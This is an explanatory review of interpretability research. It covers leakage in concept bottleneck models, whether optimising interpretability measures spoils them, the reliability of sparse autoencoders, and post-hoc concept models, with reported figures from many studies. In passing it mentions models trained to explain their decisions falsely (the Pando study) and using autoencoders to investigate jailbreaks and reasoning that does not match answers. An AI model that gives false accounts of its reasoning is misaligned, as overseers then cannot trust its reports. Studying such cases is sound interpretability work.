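The most general version of this device is a residual channel, or side channel, which sends unlabelled features straight to the label predictor. It can make up for almost any gap in the concepts, which is why Madsen and colleagues kept one in their language model after finding that removing it sharply reduced performance. But the label predictor can then rely on the channel and ignore the concepts. The channel can even hold a second copy of the concepts, as *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out.

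Developers can discourage reliance on the side channel during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model trained with the whole side channel switched off at random, so that the label predictor must learn to predict from concepts alone. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, penalise reliance on the channel directly. They make each prediction twice, once normally and once with the channel's output replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The penalty grows with the difference between the two predictions. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions match.

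On CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, the best model with a linear label predictor scored only slightly lower with the penalty (84.75%) than without it (84.94%). Many of the largest weights for predicting whether a person was young belonged to unnamed neurons without the penalty, while the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair with it.

The penalty reduced accuracy much more on a task that asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts determine the answer completely, but models with simple label predictors were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. Debot and Marra explain this with a smaller example, in which the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate "yes" from "no", so a linear predictor needs the side channel to work out the combinations. Making the last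 layer easy to read can therefore move more of the computation into the side channel, where it is hidden. Parisini and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary bottlenecks, where an overly simple last layer increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a small synthetic dataset. The models had almost the same accuracy, at 99.3% and 99.5% on concepts and 99.0% and 99.1% on the task. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values. The first model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, but the second did 30 percentage points worse because its label predictor relied on information that the true values don't contain.

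To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for a single concept is:

CTL = (information from the predicted score about the label − information from the true concept about the label) / total uncertainty about the label

They set negative results to zero and average over the concepts. Suppose the label is split evenly between yes and no, so it has one bit of uncertainty. If the true concept gives 0.2 bits about the label and the predicted score gives 0.5, the concept's leakage is 0.3. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much the predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do.

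Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost after correcting every concept ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did worse on all eight and was well above zero even for hard bottlenecks, which shouldn't leak. This weakens the claim in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that compressing the concept layer dramatically reduces leakage, because the paper measures leakage with that score and a related one that Parisini and colleagues also found unreliable.

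Parisini and colleagues used these scores to test what causes leakage. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Raising λ, the weight of the concept loss, reduced it in ordinary bottlenecks but never to zero. Above a λ of about 10, the models often failed to learn the task properly.

Other groups have proposed related measures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least correlated with the label and checks whether their learned versions predict the label better than the true concepts do. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates leaked information with trained classifiers and reports that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is.

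A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage (CTL) scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model's concept scores contain almost no hidden information because the model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Does optimising a measure of interpretability spoil it?

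The concept loss rewards scores that match the labels, but a model can reach a low loss while the exact values of those scores carry hidden task information. Concept accuracy is then weaker evidence of how the model works than it would be if nobody had trained for it. This looks like an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

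Training against one sign of leakage can also move the leakage elsewhere. Parisini and colleagues found that a stronger concept loss in concept embedding models removed leaked information from the concept probabilities but increased the information about other concepts in the vectors that the label predictor uses. Anyone who checked only the probabilities would have thought the model had improved. Anthropic researchers raised a similar worry about SoLU, an activation function that made more neurons in language models interpretable but may have hidden other features.

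Even tests based on intervention can lose value in this way. Concept embedding models usually train with some concepts set to their true values, so that they respond well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, this training made the list for a concept's true state more informative about the label than the list for its false state. A correction always selects the list for the true state, so it can improve the prediction by adding extra information about the label. They conclude that a poor response to corrections proves leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out.

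The main reply is that people can test a concept used to compute the prediction in a way they can't test a description of the model. They can change the score for "red wing" and see whether the predicted species changes as an ornithologist would expect. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is benign if it is separate from the part of the representation that people change. His method adds a loss for mistakes the label predictor makes when every concept has its true value, which trains it to respond to corrections while still using the leaked information.

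The model with 500 unlabelled neurons and 73.3% accuracy used this loss. It predicted the named concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck did and improved more when someone corrected them. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each bird species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. The overlap is better evidence than the response to corrections, because no part of the training rewarded similar weights.

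Another of his experiments is harder to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without a concept loss, but assigned 22 of its neurons to concepts and kept the loss that trains the network to respond to corrected concepts. The network responded well to corrections. Its neurons scored a bird that had the concept above one that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 94% in the model with named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that training for correction leads neurons to represent their assigned concepts. But it also means that a network can respond well to corrections even when its own concept scores are much less accurate.

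Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss under more realistic conditions, because a person who uses a model with dozens of concepts will probably correct only a few. They trained bird models with 50 concepts and a residual channel, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

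They then added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse, which cut this share to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The harm was small, since the largest increase in loss along the way averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. But the models had trained only on complete corrections, and testing them with partial ones revealed a fault that the original test had missed.

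On this evidence, optimising a measure makes it less informative, even when the measure is based on intervention. But there are many ways to intervene on a model, and evaluators can keep some of them out of training. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), task leakage fell from 0.208 to 0.145 in a model trained with a penalty on it. Encouragingly, leakage between concepts also fell substantially, although the penalty didn't apply to it.

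### How to read an accuracy figure

A successful intervention shows that a concept affects the prediction, but other information may affect it more. To interpret a concept model's accuracy, we therefore need to know how much its predictions depend on the named concepts.

If the model has a residual channel, Debot and Marra's test partly answers the question by counting how many predictions stay the same when the channel is turned off. The test doesn't detect information hidden in the concept scores. Detecting that requires comparing the concept model with one that can't use hidden information, such as Margeloiu and colleagues' oracle or a label predictor trained only on true concepts.

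Koh and colleagues published enough results to make the second comparison. On the knee x-rays, their independent bottleneck did about as well as the standard network, so its good result probably doesn't depend on leakage. On the birds, the independent model's error rate was 4.1 percentage points higher than the joint model's. Leakage may account for some of that difference, although the joint model also predicted the attributes slightly better. The error rate of a bird model that relies on its named concepts could therefore be up to 6.5 points higher than a standard network's, compared with 2.4 points higher for the joint model.

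## What is lost when concepts are extracted after training?

Extracting concepts from a trained network does not reduce its accuracy, because the extractor only reads the network's activations. However, the resulting explanation can leave out part of the computation or include concepts the network never uses. The explanation can also change when researchers repeat the extraction from a different random starting point.

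### Probes

To build a probe for legal language, a researcher runs a few thousand passages through a language model, some legal and some not, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes:

probability of the concept = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new passages, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum of its activations can recover.

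A network may ignore information that a probe can find in its activations. The activations of a model that grades knee x-rays could reveal which scanner took the picture, because scanners leave traces in the pixels. A probe for scanner type would then score well even if the grades never depended on the scanner. Sharkey and colleagues write that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. To find out whether the network uses a concept, the researcher has to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. A low score doesn't prove that the network lacks the information either, since Koh and colleagues' bird probes missed information that the network must have had.

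A probe can only detect a concept that someone has already thought of. In reverse engineering, researchers instead split the network into parts first and then ask what each part does. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for this.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a layer's activations x into a list of feature strengths z, then turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

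z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the approximation adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. The dictionary usually has several times more features than the layer has activations, to allow for superposition. Training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

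The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. This λ sets how strongly active features are penalized and is unrelated to concept labels.

Suppose a layer has two activations and a dictionary of three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). The activations (4, 3) equal both 4A + 3B and 5C. Since both descriptions are exact, their losses depend only on the sum of the strengths, which is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training pushes toward using C alone.

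Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k = 1 and the activations are (4, 2.5). The best single feature is C, with a strength of 4.7, which gives a reconstruction of (3.76, 2.82). The squared error is 0.16, under 1% of the squared length of the original. But the difference between the two activations has fallen from 1.5 to 0.94, which could matter a great deal if a later layer depends on that difference.

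Nothing in either version refers to meaning, so someone still has to name the features afterwards.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, ran the test described earlier, in which GPT-4 running on an autoencoder's reconstruction did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. By a score common in earlier work, the same autoencoder looked almost perfect, at 98.2%. That score uses a network with its activations set to zero as the baseline:

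loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Replacing activations with zeros ruins a language model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, a score of 98.2% would still mean the reconstruction raised it by 0.18 nats.

Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error, but the OpenAI team's curves fitted the results much better when they assumed that some error would remain at any dictionary size. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features.

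*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives newer figures for openly available models. Delisle and Tan replaced the activations at one middle layer with a reconstruction from 64 active features. The last column of the table is a rough conversion that assumes an original loss of 2 nats and a scaling exponent of 0.06 with no floor.

| Model | Rise in loss (nats) | Compute needed to win it back |
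|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 1.9 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 2.5 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, corrected autoencoder | 0.065 | 1.7 times |

These gaps are much smaller than the tenfold gap for GPT-4, but the models, layers and texts all differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method has improved. Each figure also covers only one layer, and replacing several at once would probably widen the gap.

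The correction in the last row deals with massive activations, the huge values that a few tokens produce in a few positions. Massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variation along one direction in the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied. An autoencoder that gets this direction right scores well even if it reconstructs everything else badly. The standard Qwen autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, so the features could describe the remaining variation.

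For most of the tested published autoencoders that normalise activations before training, the usual score understated the error by only a few per cent. But in Gemma Scope 2, a large collection from Google, the error outside the main direction was typically about twice the reported error.

Researchers have other ways to reduce the loss. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a design with a learned activation function, which lowered reconstruction error at equal sparsity in all eight main comparisons. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) briefly trained some of their autoencoders further, penalising changes in the language model's predictions as well as errors in the reconstructed activations. They add that they have become less enthusiastic about inventing new kinds of autoencoder, and that researchers have no agreed measure of how good an autoencoder is.

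### Different runs find different features

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with features that the network doesn't use. In the example above, 4A + 3B and 5C rebuilt the same activations equally well. One check is to train an autoencoder twice on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights, and see whether the same features appear.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature from one autoencoder training run with its best counterpart in another. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Two runs on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their features, and two runs on Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in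 any one run appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the features that the runs did not share made sense to a reader, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses patterns that another run would find, and a convincing description of a feature is not evidence that it will recur. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

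In five of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, the features that mattered most to the output were less likely to recur in another run than features chosen at random. They ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. Between 43 and 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Massive activations were again the cause. An autoencoder can build the dominant direction from many different sets of partly aligned features, and each run learned a different set. After the correction, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, though, the share of features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

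Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older, smaller language model. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words. Together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but the runs divided that region into different features.

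Although this seems to contradict Delisle and Tan, who also studied GPT-2, both results can hold if a few features at the top of the ranking are accidents of training and most of the other influential ones are not. In Delisle and Tan's study, the partly aligned features that rebuilt the dominant direction, and so distorted the top of the ranking, made up only about 1% of each dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most across runs. After brief tuning, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one, so researchers can gain some stability by doing extra runs.

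### Comparisons with random features

An artificial dataset allows a stricter test, because the researchers know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active often and others rarely, as in real models. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were common ones.

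When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the closely related BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor indicator of whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

Real networks come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly random. One version fixed the feature directions at their random starting values. Another fixed the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let the directions move but kept each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting value. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the random baselines came close to the trained autoencoders on several standard tests:

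| Test | Trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, for example, a successful change makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

Calling the soft-frozen version "random" understates how much it learned. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its full length, and the encoder was trainable too. The strictly frozen versions did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance compared with 85% for the trained autoencoder. For BatchTopK, fixing the directions also cut the editing score to about 0.6. Training clearly adds something, but an autoencoder with one half fixed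 at random should not come so close to a fully trained one on tests that researchers have used as evidence of real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of those tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

A more practical question is whether users learn anything from SAE features that they couldn't learn from a method that takes less compute. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each decision, such as whether to buy a car, came with ten pieces of information, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to explain them falsely, and the rest weren't trained to explain them.

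Another language model then saw ten decisions from one copy and had to predict others. The table gives its accuracy with different kinds of help.

| Help given | No explanation taught | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
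| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. Asking the model worked best when its answers were true, and relevance patching worked best otherwise. SAE features made no reliable difference in any of the results.

Zhong and colleagues attributed this to the difference between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses. Scores from the two gradient methods separated the pieces of information in the hidden rule from the rest fairly well, while SAE scores did no better than chance. However, the SAEs came from an existing collection for Gemma 2 and had not been trained on the altered copies. SAEs trained on those copies might have done better.

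Korznikov and colleagues list other studies from 2025 in which SAEs generalised poorly or did worse than alternatives on practical tasks. Replies to such criticism mostly concern how researchers choose and use features. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by changing five features picked from the 50 most important. With the original ranking, they failed every time on three models. Excluding features that merely rebuilt the dominant direction raised the success rate to 32% on Pythia-1.4B, 9% on GPT-2 and 4% on Qwen. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate was about 64% with or without the exclusion. Bad feature selection therefore explains some of the failures, but far from all.

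Extraction has had clearer practical successes where a later test does not depend on the features being named correctly. For example, *AnyBottle*'s concept models match their black-box teachers. Explaining a model after training also succeeded in *Pando*, where gradients helped predict decisions that the model had described incorrectly. McDougall and colleagues still favour SAEs for investigating odd behaviour in real models, including successful attempts to get round safety training and reasoning that doesn't match the answer.

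### Equally accurate networks can work differently

Even if every run of an autoencoder gave the same features, those features would describe only one network. Retraining could produce a network with the same accuracy but different internals. Suppose every bird of one species has both a white wing bar and a pale eye ring. One network might rely on the wing bar and another on the eye ring, and their test scores would be the same until a photograph hid one of the markings. Rudin's Rashomon set, the many different models that fit a dataset about equally well, suggests that such cases are common.

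Parisini and colleagues' two concept models, which were almost equally accurate although one relied far more on leaked information, are a measured example.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. An auditor who must approve one network needs to know how that network works, even if its workings are an accident of training. But a scientist who hopes to learn from a network which signs predict a disease needs to know whether other accurate networks rely on the same signs, and extracting features from a single network can't show that.

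There is some evidence that networks converge. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that identified corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures. Concept labels may also make networks more alike. Espinosa Zarlenga's two independent bottlenecks had their largest weights on nearly the same concepts. This is partly because both models were restricted to the same 22 named concepts, whereas two autoencoders can learn different ones.

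### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) directly compares SAE features with supervised concepts. SAEs and concept bottlenecks both learn a set of directions in activation space and combine them with non-negative weights. The possible combinations form a cone, like the wedge between two arrows drawn from the same point. On this view, the methods differ in how they choose the directions, with a concept bottleneck using labels and an SAE using reconstruction error.

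The researchers trained SAEs and concept bottlenecks on the same image networks and measured how closely the two agreed. One measure, R², is the share of variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that all the SAE features together can predict. The other is the average match between each SAE feature and its closest concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated both measurements with an untrained, random SAE.

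| Images and network | R², trained | R², random | Match, trained | Match, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Birds, DINOv2 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, DINOv2 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The bird results are less impressive than an R² of 0.96 suggests, because a random SAE reaches 0.85. The ImageNet results are stronger evidence that training finds structure also present in supervised concepts. In both cases the information is spread over many features, and few features correspond closely to one concept. Low match scores are partly expected, because the average includes SAE features that nobody wrote a label for.

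A third measure, coverage, is how much of the supervised directions a non-negative mix of SAE directions can rebuild. Random SAEs scored much higher (0.65 to 0.91) than trained ones (0.01 to 0.25). Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions are spread so widely that non-negative mixes of them can rebuild almost anything. They warn against relying on any one measure. The trained SAEs' low scores also depend on the type of autoencoder. On the bird data, the original design with a sparsity penalty reached 0.58 to 0.75.

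The supervised models are also an imperfect standard. The main reference was the jointly trained bottleneck, the type most prone to leakage, so some of the agreement could come from extra information hidden in the concept scores rather than from the named concepts. Rocchi and colleagues report similar conclusions with other bottlenecks and describe human concepts as a partial check rather than the ground truth.

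### Concepts that nobody listed

A supervised bottleneck can only contain concepts that someone thought to label, but networks sometimes solve problems in ways no expert would have listed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network, built like a language model, that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would add the numbers and subtract a full turn if needed, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only by studying the network after training.

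Researchers can also use SAEs to look for patterns in how models behave. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes an autoencoder whose input is a representation of each word in context and the probabilities that different language models gave that word. Its features pick out specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another, without anyone specifying them in advance.

Extraction is less likely to find an unlisted concept if the concept is rare. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the autoencoders found mostly the common features, and the features that were seldom active were the least consistent across Paulo and Belrose's runs. A safety researcher looking for unusual behaviour may care most about these rare features.

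## Is it better to convert a trained network than to train an interpretable one from scratch?

If a good black box already exists, converting it usually takes less compute than training an interpretable network from scratch, and the result is often at least as accurate. It is less clear which route is better when neither network exists yet. Most studies of conversion compare the converted network only with the black box it came from. The few that also compare it with another interpretable model seldom give both the same data, concept labels and compute. Among the studies in this section, only the one on B-cos networks matches the total amount of training.

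### Adding a concept bottleneck to a frozen network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the trained network as it is and replace only its last layer. For each concept, they run 50 pictures that show it and 50 that don't through the network, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary becomes the concept's vector, c. A new picture's score for that concept is:

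score = (activations · c) / ‖c‖²

A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the scores. Training pushes most of its weights to zero, so a reader can see which concepts count for or against each class.

The concept pictures can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label the task's own training data. If the network is CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into one shared space, the method doesn't need concept pictures either, because CLIP's representation of the word "stripes" can serve as the vector for stripes.

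An optional last step trains a second linear classifier, called a residual channel, on the full activations to correct the concept model's errors while the concept model stays fixed. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and for the bird dataset. For the two skin lesion datasets, it gives AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

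| Task | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

With eight concepts, the converted network nearly matched the original on HAM10000 but not on ISIC, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that eight were enough on both skin datasets. Accuracy fell sharply on CIFAR because the bank of 170 general concepts was too coarse for the classes. Replacing it with several hundred concepts that CLIP encoded from text reduced the drop to 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.1 on CIFAR-100.

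The residual recovers most of the remaining accuracy. On CIFAR, it changed the concept model's prediction mostly when that model had low confidence and was probably wrong. But on CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, so it must have changed the prediction for at least 16% of the images.

On the bird dataset, an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on the same frozen ResNet-18 with the same 112 concepts reached 62.9% accuracy, better than the post-hoc version and slightly better than the original network. But it needed about 20 times as many concept annotations as the post-hoc model to reach the same accuracy. Because the backbone was frozen in both cases, this result compares ways of using labels and doesn't show what would happen if the whole network had been trained with the concepts from the start.

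Deleting a concept from the last layer changes every prediction that used it, so deletion is a practical test of whether the concepts matter. In one scenario, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, and the test pictures had no cats. Thirty volunteers looked at the ten most heavily weighted concepts for the affected class in nine such scenarios and removed those that seemed irrelevant. They took about 34 seconds per scenario, and average accuracy on the class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Fine-tuning on pictures from the new setting raised accuracy to 82.4%. In a separate test, the researchers knew which concept was misleading. Removing it and rescaling the other weights added 9.3 points without the residual but only 5.8 with it, probably because the residual still carried the misleading cue.

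### Doing without concept labels

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automate the whole process in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They prompt GPT-3, a language model, to list the features, surroundings and broader categories that go with each class. They delete concepts that are too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or absent from the training pictures. CLIP then scores how well each remaining concept fits each picture, and these scores replace human labels.

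For each concept, training finds a weighted sum of the frozen network's activations that rises and falls with CLIP's scores, with the highest-scoring pictures counting most. The researchers drop any concept that still matches CLIP poorly on held-out pictures. A sparse last layer with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class makes the prediction. The process takes between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor.

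The backbones were CLIP's ResNet-50 for CIFAR, a ResNet-18 trained on the birds, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for the last two datasets in the table. As a control, the fourth column gives the accuracy of the original network with an equally sparse last layer and no concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | Original, sparse last layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
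| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The label-free bottleneck loses between 2.4 and 5.0 points. On three of the datasets it beats the sparse control, so requiring a short, readable last layer accounts for more of the loss there than using concepts does.

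Oikarinen and colleagues also report a lead of almost 15 points over the post-hoc bottleneck on the bird dataset, 74.3% against 59.6%. Most of that lead comes from the difference in baseline accuracy. Both groups took their ResNet-18 from the same public collection, but the post-hoc group measured its accuracy at 61.2% and Oikarinen's group measured it at 76.7%. Each method lost 2.4 points relative to its own baseline.

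Newer methods change the source of the concepts or the backbone. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts candidate concepts from the trained network's representation and uses multimodal language models to describe and score them. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts a frozen general-purpose vision model. On two datasets, it reports higher accuracy than every method it was compared with, including a linear probe on the same model. That probe scored lower than the vision model's developers had reported, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

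### Do the converted concepts keep their meaning?

As earlier sections described, a weakness of these accuracy figures is that random concepts can also score well. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) found that post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks on CIFAR-100 were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks using the same number of random directions.

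They then tested the concepts directly on artificial pictures of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. The task had 36 classes. After training each bottleneck, they replaced its learned last layer with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. If each score measures the concept it is named after, accuracy should stay high.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned last layer | Task accuracy, correct rule |
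|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures were visible when the last layer was learned. Random errors in the labels did little harm because they tend to cancel out during training, but systematic errors don't. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" direction will come to represent water. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts, which probably explains how it could label 85% of them correctly, since most were absent, and still give the correct rule almost no detections to use.

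This was a hard test for CLIP and Grounding DINO, which were trained on natural images and here had to label geometric shapes on a white background. Their labels may be much better for photographs. The first row of the table matters more for choosing between conversion and training from scratch. With accurate labels from the right kind of picture, the conversion preserved the concepts perfectly, so freezing the network was not the problem. However, the network had already learned to identify objects by these attributes, which made the concepts easy to find.

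### Teaching a black box to respond to corrections

Koh and colleagues saw a further drawback in reading concepts from a finished network. Even an accurate probe doesn't tell anyone how to change the activations so that one concept changes and nothing else does. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a way to do it in three steps. They train a probe to read the concepts from one layer's activations, z. When a user corrects a concept, they search for new activations, z′, that minimise:

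λ × (mismatch between the probe's reading of z′ and the corrected concepts) + (distance between z′ and z)

They then run the rest of the network on z′ to get a new prediction.

Suppose a layer has two activations, (1, 3), and the probe's score for fluid in the lungs is the first minus the second, which gives −2, or "absent". A doctor says that fluid is present, which requires a score of 2. Both (3, 1) and (5, 3) would give that score, but the search chooses (3, 1) because it is closer to the original. The smaller change keeps the rest of the layer's information as intact as possible.

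The edit may still not affect an ordinary network's prediction, because the network wasn't trained to use the concept. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the layers after the edited one to predict correctly from edited activations. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the probe remains valid. Only a small validation set needs concept labels.

The experiments compared this network with a jointly trained concept bottleneck, a post-hoc bottleneck and the unmodified black box. The datasets were artificial tabular data, AwA2's photographs of animals (with a ResNet-18 backbone and 85 attributes), and MIMIC-CXR's hospital chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to predict whether there was any finding, with 13 other labels from radiologists' reports as concepts. The table gives AUROC before anyone corrects a concept.

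| Data | Black box | Concept bottleneck | Post-hoc bottleneck | Fine-tuned black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.707 | 0.695 |
| Animals | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.808 |

The differences on the artificial data are within the variation between runs. On the X-rays, the fine-tuned network beat the bottleneck by about 0.04. Two other ways of fine-tuning on the same validation data did not improve the black box, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

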